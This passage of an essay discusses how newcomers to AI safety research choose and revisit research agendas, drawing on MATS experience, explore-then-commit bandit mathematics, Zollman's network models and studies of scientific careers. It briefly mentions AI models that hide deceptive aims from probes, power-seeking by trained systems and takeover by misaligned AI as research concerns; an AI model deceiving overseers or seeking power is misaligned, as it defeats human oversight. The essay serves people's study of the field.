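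Wentworth's account of who enters the field also seems out of date, at least for MATS. He blames recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He wants people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who could borrow mathematical tools to approach problems that stop others. But according to a commenter with figures from MATS, only about 20% of its fellows over roughly four cohorts had been undergraduates. In the latest round of applications, student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, social media posts and courses. This weakens his recruitment advice but does not affect the selection argument, because a physicist also needs another grant after six months.

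### Working on an agenda without knowing why

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* describes how the same problem affects an individual's research. Newcomers end up working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. Its two examples are circuits, a kind of interpretability that traces small mechanisms inside a neural network, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under severe uncertainty. The essay warns that these newcomers don't develop their own views, and that their research becomes harder because they don't know what a solution has to achieve.

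Suppose someone joins a project on probes that detect deception and learns that the aim is to raise the detection rate. They let the probe use the model's written answer as well as its internal activity, and the rate goes up. But the team built the probe to catch a model whose answers give nothing away. Someone who knew this would have seen that the improvement might disappear with such a model.

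The essay also warns against treating a senior researcher's way of dividing up the problem as a fact. Newcomers hear that alignment has an outer part, giving a system the right goal in training, and an inner part, making sure the system adopts it. They then try to solve one part without noticing that the division is a framework they could question or replace. Others spend months on something that seems useful, such as practicing machine learning, without knowing which problem it is for or when to stop.

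As a remedy, *7 traps* suggests trying to solve the whole alignment problem, partly with the "game tree" exercise that Wentworth also used. The essay claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, and it doesn't recommend Rice's two years. It advises people to write down their own ideas before they have read everything, but warns that they can overcorrect on every point.

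Some readers thought the advice would produce people who resemble existing researchers. One replied that new ideas in young fields had often come from people with many years of broad education, and from scattered research that wasn't aimed at a distant final goal. Nobody has solved alignment, so nobody knows whether being able to discuss current research is the right preparation. Another reader, who expected a critical moment within ten years, replied that two years of general study could take up most of the time left. A third thought people with successful careers in other fields were less likely to accept a senior researcher's views uncritically, but more likely to think their own field could quickly correct everyone else's mistakes.

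A favourable reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that people can do excellent alignment research by following well-developed curiosity and taste, without working backwards from the goal of solving alignment. This objection is deeper and applies to both essays. If it is right, some newcomers don't need to explain how their project reduces risk. It is less helpful to those who took their project from someone else rather than choosing it out of curiosity.

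In 2025, a participant in MATS's fourth and eighth cohorts reported that some fellows in the eighth had apparently never really thought about existential risk from AI. Oliver Habryka had claimed that half the people finishing a MATS programme couldn't explain why AI might pose such a risk, and the participant thought this was "somewhat true". However, most fellows in the eighth cohort were very concerned about the risk, and an informal poll suggested that a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book.

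This is one person's impression, and ordering a book is a poor test of understanding. The former fellow suggested a better test, in which applicants would have to explain ideas without internet access or a language model, such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. Fellows in the fourth cohort had to take an introductory online course before they started, but those in the eighth did not. For summer 2026, MATS scored how applicants ranked AI risks, but someone can rank risks in the expected order without being able to explain them.

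One commenter saw little need for fellows to be convinced of the risk. They argued that someone can build good tools for alignment researchers out of curiosity or pride in the work, and that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. They concluded that the field needs skilled people more than people who can explain the arguments, and that mentors should choose the fellows they want. The commenter later partly changed their mind, because a mentor may think only about finishing the current project, while MATS also has to consider what fellows will do for the rest of their careers.

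Another reply gave the example of the fifth MATS cohort, in which about a third to a half of the projects were in interpretability. The commenter thought the field would now be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that agenda without the knowledge to judge it. MATS later moved away from this concentration, though the commenter wasn't sure how that happened. Fellows who can't judge an agenda depend on someone else to notice when too many people are working on it.

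### The case for committing early

Waiting to choose an agenda also has drawbacks. A newcomer with no research experience may read about strategy for two years and still be unable to tell a promising agenda from a hopeless one, because some of the knowledge needed comes only from doing the work. Someone who has trained a probe and watched it fail on slightly different data can judge claims about probes much better than someone who has only read them.

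Working on someone else's problem also teaches skills that are useful in almost any empirical agenda. One researcher often found that safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring lacked basic precautions, such as comparing a new method with a simple existing one, repeating a run with different random seeds, or reporting how uncertain a result was. A mentor will usually correct these mistakes within weeks, whatever the project. The newcomer also earns a reference, which would be hard to get while studying strategy alone.

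A researcher near the end of a PhD in AI governance advised people in their first couple of years to treat research like a startup, testing ideas on an audience with little effort before committing to them. The researcher claimed that 80% to 100% of newcomers' project ideas are bad and that newcomers usually can't tell. Ideally, a senior person provides the project. Otherwise, newcomers should write down at least ten ideas, ask someone senior to pick the best, and notice which ones interest people. They should also go where they can get supervision and take on important work that senior people find too tedious. The researcher had interviewed about 40 AI researchers, and as a result people came to see the researcher as an expert on certain topics.

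The writer's own career had followed this pattern. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the writer spent a day collecting AI researchers' reactions from Twitter. Colleagues were excited by the list, and the writer made the subject part of the PhD. Later, a colleague called the writer's remark in a meeting interesting and original, and the remark led to a successful paper. But the writer pursued a third project despite a lukewarm response, and people changed their minds when they saw a draft. The writer thought that having more experience by then justified trusting the idea.

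One objection was that this trains people to please senior researchers. AI governance divides fairly well into smaller problems newcomers can take on, but technical alignment may have no agreed way to be divided. The critic thought the best early work in AI safety had come from curiosity, reasoning from first principles and ignoring authority. He cited, among other examples, an influential paper on how a trained system might develop goals of its own. Someone else replied that the paper was a poor example of ignoring authority, because its junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere.

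The comparison with startups also has a weakness. Customers can usually tell whether a product works for them, so their reactions are good evidence. Senior researchers can tell whether a safety paper is interesting and competent, but often can't tell whether it will reduce the risk. A newcomer who is guided by their reactions will pick up the field's current interests, along with any mistakes that most of its members share.

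The advice still has support from technical research. An experienced alignment researcher thought more than 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, had bad ideas in this sense. They often didn't know the existing work, misunderstood what the field was trying to do or lacked intuitions from practical experience. The researcher recommended deferring to experts for about three years and then trusting one's own judgement, because advancing knowledge requires a detailed view of one's own. The 95% figure isn't based on survey data, but the reasons given are plausible, and a mentor can correct each of these problems.

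The recommendation depends on getting regular feedback. The same researcher would not tell a newcomer to take an idea from a senior person and then work on it alone. If an expert has only five minutes and suggests a topic, the newcomer should work out how solving it would reduce the risk, and may reasonably choose something else. This matters for independent researchers, who can get a topic from a mentor more easily than weekly feedback.

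### A project, an agenda and a belief

The case for committing early is strong for a first project but much weaker for a belief in an agenda. For a first project, newcomers need something they can finish, someone to check the work, and a reason to think they'll learn from it. They don't need to think it belongs to the best agenda. Adopting an agenda means planning several projects around it, and probably looking for jobs and references among people who share it, so newcomers should understand its main assumption and what would count against it. Believing in an agenda means thinking that solving its problems would reduce the risk from AI. A person can work on an agenda for years while thinking this only moderately likely.

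Rice's two years make most sense as time for forming beliefs, and a newcomer can do projects during them. The advice to borrow a senior researcher's question fits first projects best. *7 traps* is mainly about people who moved from a project to an agenda without examining the reasons for it.

BlueDot and MATS ask applicants how their work could reduce risk, BlueDot in its grant applications and MATS in its research plans. The question is sensible, but it encourages someone who mainly wants to learn to write as if they were already convinced. The engineer in the earlier example could answer more honestly that she wants to learn to run experiments, has chosen probes because a mentor can supervise her, and doubts that a probe trained on instructed lies will catch a model that hides its aims. A funder might learn more from this than from a confident argument copied from her course. But she can't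 be sure of that, and in a competitive application, such an answer could hurt her chances.

A physics PhD student who wanted to contribute to alignment but had no research ideas of his own asked what to do. He was willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions, but worried that MATS would lead him into streetlighting, or working on tractable problems instead of important ones. One person recommended MATS anyway, because he could argue with others about their priorities, learn how several agendas work, and stop after the fellowship if his project proved useless. Another advised him to think about minds and AI from scratch with other physicists before the existing field influenced him too much. This person expected a useless project to reduce his motivation and surround him with people who would pull him towards similar work long after the fellowship ended.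 The two disagreed mainly about whether he would still be able to walk away from his first project.

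## What early commitment does to independent thinking

Nobody seems to have tracked AI safety newcomers to find out how many can still abandon their first research agenda. MATS asks its alumni whether they work in the field, and Clay traced people from one fellowship to the next, but neither recorded who changed agenda or why, so the direct evidence is limited to testimony.

Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quotes Rohin Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, who says people enter an area by looking at what others are doing and spending a few minutes or hours wondering why. Shah started that way himself and thinks it works well as a start. But he sees people stay on the same path for years without rechecking the argument for it, and he expects this to make much of their work far less useful than it could be. This is his impression, and he doesn't give a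 count of how many people do it.

Even a good count of agenda changes would be hard to interpret. Someone might leave interpretability out of deference to a famous researcher who lost interest in it, or stay after working through the objections. A useful study would have to record fellows' reasons for their choice of agenda at the start and again two years later.

### One researcher's move from deference to judgement

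Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), describes taking the advice to think for himself too seriously. He believed that, before he graduated, he had to work out alone whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best. Working on something because cleverer people endorsed it seemed low-status to him. The pressure made him so anxious that he nearly gave up on the field.

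He then realised he could explore at little risk, since he could still go into finance a year or two later. He took a year out and did three internships in a row: mathematical safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, experiments on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked the researchers he met how their work would reduce the risk. At the end of the year he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, without being sure it was his best option.

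Nanda formed most of his own views after that decision, gradually replacing deference with his own reasoning. He started out thinking that something smarter than people sounded dangerous and that clever people were worried. By 2022 he could describe a mechanism in which training produces a system with its own goal, which gives it a reason to seek power. He pointed out that he was still deferring to others at several steps, such as whether current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence at all.

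He also argues for committing before the replacement is complete. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things. A newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views. This depends on focus making people more productive. If someone who split a year ten ways did a tenth of a year's useful work on each agenda, the expected value would be the same as committing to one. Picking at random also matters because it would spread a hundred newcomers across all ten agendas. If they all picked the most famous researcher, the other nine agendas would get nobody.

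Deferring to the field as a whole is not a simple alternative, because experts disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected.

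Nanda's later career is some evidence that people can revise an agenda they adopted early. In his summary of an interview from July 2025, Rob Wiblin writes that Nanda stopped hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models and came to see it as one useful tool among many. In the transcript, published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself a big convert to probes, which he considers simple and boring but effective.

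He gave up the most ambitious hope for his agenda but stayed in interpretability. By then he was running a team and could change its direction, which a fellow waiting for a mentor's endorsement can't do. His is also a success story, whereas *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes an unsuccessful attempt to do the same thing.

### Exploring before committing

Nanda's year of internships resembles a strategy that mathematicians call explore-then-commit. A learner with K options and T rounds tries each option N times, then uses the one with the best average result for all the remaining rounds. Regret is the value lost compared with using the best option from the start. For a newcomer, the options are research agendas and a round might be a month's work, so the trial period would last N × K months.

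If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the trial period costs at most NK. After that, the learner may have chosen the wrong option because of luck. The error in each average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer trial costs more but makes the choice more reliable. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, derives the standard bound for a well-chosen N:

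Expected regret ≤ T^(2/3) × O(K log T)^(1/3)

The O notation leaves out a constant that doesn't depend on K or T. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) achieves this bound with N proportional to (T√(log T)/K)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, which changes slowly, someone with eight times as much time should explore for four times as long. Someone with eight times as many agendas should explore for twice as long in total, giving each agenda a quarter as much time as before.

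Here is a small example. A newcomer has two agendas to choose from and no idea which is better. The random variation in a month's results is twice as large as the true difference between the agendas. The last three columns give the expected number of months spent on the worse agenda, depending on how much time the newcomer has altogether:

| Months trying each agenda | Chance of then choosing the better one | 12 months in total | 24 months in total | 60 months in total |
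|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 4.5 | 8.2 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 76% | 5.0 | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 84% | Not possible | 9.3 | 15.0 |

With a year left, the newcomer does best to spend two months trying each agenda. The best trial length rises to four months with two years left and eight months with five. Having less time therefore justifies exploring less, though even with one year left, the trials take a third of it.

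The example works only because I specified the size of the difference. *Online Learning* (2019) describes the need to know this size as the strategy's main drawback. The best trial length depends on the gaps between the options, which a learner is unlikely to know before the trial.

A learner can do better than committing once and for all by using UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by its average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance is larger for options the learner has tried less often. The learner always takes the option with the highest score, so a neglected option eventually gets another chance. With K options and T rounds, regret grows roughly as √(KT), more slowly than when the learner commits once. But this assumes that switching has no penalty, and a researcher who switches has to learn new skills and find new referees.

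### What a short trial can't reveal

The mathematics applies to a learner who sees the value of each round as soon as it ends, but researchers can't see the value of their work that quickly. After two months on debate, a newcomer knows whether the experiments ran and whether the mentor was helpful, but not whether debate will help people supervise a system much more capable than they are, which may take years to find out.

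If the noise in the example were ten times greater, spending eight months on each agenda would raise the chance of choosing correctly only from 50% to 54%. Over five years, this would save the newcomer less than two months on the worse agenda, and changing projects could easily take that long.

Bias is a worse problem than noise, because more trials don't remove it. A newcomer's early results mostly show how tractable an agenda is. Anyone who tried both problems in Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob and followed the visible results would always choose Bob's, whether or not it was more useful. A beginner's bad month may also reflect the beginner's skills more than the agenda. Someone with weak mathematics will do badly at agent foundations at first, even if it is the right agenda.

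The value of an agenda also changes as AI systems change, whereas the bound assumes that each option's average value stays the same. A newcomer who tried interpretability in 2022 would have learned little about the simple probes that Nanda later favoured.

A trial is still good evidence about what a newcomer can observe, such as whether they enjoy the work and learn quickly from that mentor. To judge whether an agenda would reduce the risk, they have to examine the argument for it. Doing the research helps with this only where the argument includes a claim they can test.

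### When a whole group gives up too soon

A field can settle on the wrong agenda even if every newcomer explores sensibly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman shows how this can happen to researchers who are honest and share all their results.

In his example, four medical researchers can each work on an old treatment or a new one. They already know how well the old one works, and they learn nothing about the new one by working on the old one. Each works on whichever treatment seems better. The new one is better, but the two researchers testing it both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

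Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6 for each disappointing result. Two such results multiply the odds by 4/9. Researcher D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of about 1.94 to 1. After both results her odds are 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Works on | Belief after both results |
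|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two disappointing results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her confidence in the new treatment would have been 0.56, and she would have run another experiment. That experiment would have had a 60% chance of encouraging her and returning her confidence to 0.66.

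Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers either sat in a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results, saw everyone's results, or sat in a circle with one member connected to everybody. The simple circle found the better method most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was much faster. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable. After bad results, about four times as many people changed method in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network of that size.

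AI safety has a similar structure, because research on interpretability reveals little about whether agent foundations would have worked. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) gives good reasons to doubt that newcomers should therefore hear less about each other's results.

They repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the better one 50.1%. In groups of ten making 1,000 attempts each per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. The circle had a larger advantage in Zollman's simulations because his researchers had very weak evidence. In 1,000 attempts, they would expect 501 successes if the new method was better and 499 if it was worse, while chance typically moves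 the total by about 16. At 52.5%, the expected totals are 525 and 475, so a single batch gives strong evidence of which method is better.

Larger groups also gained less from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, the circle always found the better method, and the connected group found it in 99.12% of runs. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, while the connected group took 20. I doubt anyone worried about powerful AI arriving soon would accept that delay to raise the chance of finding the better method by less than one percentage point.

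Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when a problem is hard to learn about because the methods are similar in value, the group is small, and each round brings little data. AI safety plausibly meets the last two conditions. Its research agendas may differ a lot in value, but current evidence barely distinguishes them, which has much the same effect as a small difference in the model. The danger Zollman describes could therefore be real in AI safety, but nobody has measured it, and the models leave out much of how researchers choose their work.

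Withholding results is also a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have people keep investigating a method that looks less promising, or require stronger evidence before anyone accepts or rejects it. In a related model, researchers sometimes try the other method at random. The circle did better than the connected group when they rarely did this, but worse when they did it often. Connected groups also did better in a model where some members tried to push the others towards a conclusion. This is relevant to AI safety because companies pay many of its researchers.

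The researchers in Zollman's model share evidence, but newcomers often share opinions, which can mislead a group in a different way. Nanda describes an information cascade in which he works on something because Alice thinks it matters, Bob is persuaded because two people now believe it, and Charlie because three do. Suppose Alice's evidence justifies raising confidence from 50% to 60%. If Bob treats Alice's and Nanda's opinions as independent, he reaches 69%, and Charlie, making the same mistake with three opinions, reaches 77%, although Alice's evidence is still all they have. Sharing reasons as well as opinions would correct this.

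### Evidence from scientific careers

Studies of scientists in general offer better data than studies of AI safety researchers, though the careers are different. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy, Chown and colleagues, 2021) covers 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful work, measured for scientists by citations. People tended to work on varied topics before a hot streak and to narrow their focus once it began. Hot streaks were associated with exploring first and then focusing, but not with either alone. This fits explore-then-commit well, but people may also narrow their focus because something has started to succeed.

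*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses records of nearly 40,000 scientists and almost 1.2 million papers from 1960 to 2017. It compares protégés of mentors who later won prizes with similar protégés of mentors who had similar records but didn't win. The first group were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. Protégés succeeded most when they studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. So a good mentor seemed to help most when the protégé didn't simply continue the mentor's agenda. However, matching similar protégés can't rule out that the most able were also the most willing to leave that agenda.

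However, papers are less likely to be highly cited when researchers move away from their previous work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each of about 26 million papers was from its authors' earlier work. About 7% of the closest papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the furthest. This penalty appeared at every career stage and has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to new topics, which makes it less likely that the penalty exists only because struggling researchers are the ones who move.

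This finding need not contradict the other two studies, because they measure different things. Hill and colleagues measure how well a paper in a new area does, while Liu and colleagues look at what follows a period of varied work. A scientist could write three mediocre papers in unfamiliar areas and then a very good series in one of them. The protégés in Ma and colleagues' study could also have moved away from their mentors gradually, building on their own earlier work at each step. Together, the studies support exploring early and then staying with one area long enough to become good at it.

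Funding terms affect how freely researchers can change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, whereas the government grants had shorter cycles and funded specified projects. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. The institute's scientists also produced 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. The institute chose its scientists carefully, so some of the gap may reflect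 talent the adjustment missed.

I would be cautious about applying any of this to a three-month fellowship. These scientists had decades for exploration to produce results, and the biologists had already run successful laboratories. A fellow who spends six of the 12 weeks exploring may finish with nothing to show an employer. On the other hand, fellows have very little previous work to move away from, except for those who have already changed fields once, such as physicists.

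All four studies also measure success mainly by citations and prizes, which depend on what other scientists value. A whole field can cite work on the wrong problem.

### Practices that might protect judgement

People in AI safety recommend several habits for continuing to think independently after committing to an agenda. No one seems to have tested these habits on newcomers, so the argument for them depends on how well they address the problems above.

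The easiest safeguard is to write down the reasons for a project. Rogers-Smith suggests an "impact plan", a story of how the work leads to a good outcome, with each leap in the argument marked. Nanda recommends spending an hour with a blank document, arguing for a conclusion and then attacking whatever feels dubious. He also separates what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes after considering other people's views, which helps to prevent information cascades. He still defers to others a lot when making big decisions.

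Written reasons for a project can turn into a defence of it, especially if a funder or mentor will read them. They are more useful if they say what evidence would change the writer's mind. The engineer in the earlier example did this when she decided in advance what to do if her probe caught fewer than 15 of 100 lies. A private copy would also let her record doubts that might hurt a grant application.

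Tekofsky (2022) published her commitments in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* at the start of a grant. She worried that approval from readers would gradually change what she worked on. She promised to show her unfinished work and confusions, explore new paths, and keep an overall picture of alignment in which she could explain each project. She thought all newcomers should keep such a picture.

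Tekofsky also guessed how exploring would affect her chances of doing useful work. If she aimed for new paths, she expected a 20% chance of ending up on a useful one, including a 10% chance of finding one nobody had found before. If she aimed for known paths, she expected an 81% chance of ending up on a useful one, including a 1% chance that it would be new. On these figures, aiming for new paths is better only if finding a useful new direction is worth about eight times as much as joining a known one. She would also give some credit for documented dead ends, because they save other people time. She stresses that the numbers describe her intuitions. A public promise also creates an audience, which may reward dramatic new ideas as readily as safe ones.

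Setting fixed dates for reconsidering a project addresses Shah's complaint. These dates work best before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a MATS fellow applying for an extension or a grantee applying for more money. Nanda suggests spending about 10% of one's time on strategy and forming views, which is six working days in a 12-week fellowship, and more before major career decisions.

Setting a date to reconsider an agenda can also stop someone from quitting too early, as long as they don't reopen the question after every setback. But a strict rule for quitting can also keep someone on a worse option. In Zollman's example, a researcher who gave up after one disappointing result would abandon the better treatment 40% of the time. If she ran five experiments and gave up only after at least four disappointing results, she would abandon it just 9% of the time, but she would also keep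 a worse treatment 66% of the time. No rule avoids both mistakes when the evidence is this weak, so she would need many more experiments or a better test.

Trying several agendas takes the most time. Rogers-Smith passes on a suggestion from Shah to spend about 50 hours reading about one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. Two such trials would take 200 of the 260 hours the engineer had free over six months, leaving too little time for her SPAR project. Rogers-Smith warns people not to conclude too much from having little to say, since the aim is to find out whether they enjoy the work and find it productive. For the engineer, one trial would probably be enough if the agenda were very unlike her own, ideally one whose researchers think probes won't help. Even if she returned to probes, she would understand the best objections to them.

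Some newcomers can reasonably do much less independent thinking. Nanda thinks a research assistant or engineer can be very useful without a detailed view of their own, by finding someone they trust and following that person's advice. According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind was willing in 2022 to talk to prospective research contributors who had only a basic knowledge of alignment, though they would have to trust DeepMind to choose valuable research and couldn't lead any themselves. Someone who later wants to lead research will need to form their own views while working on another person's agenda, so even a contributor has a reason to keep a written list of the points on which they defer.
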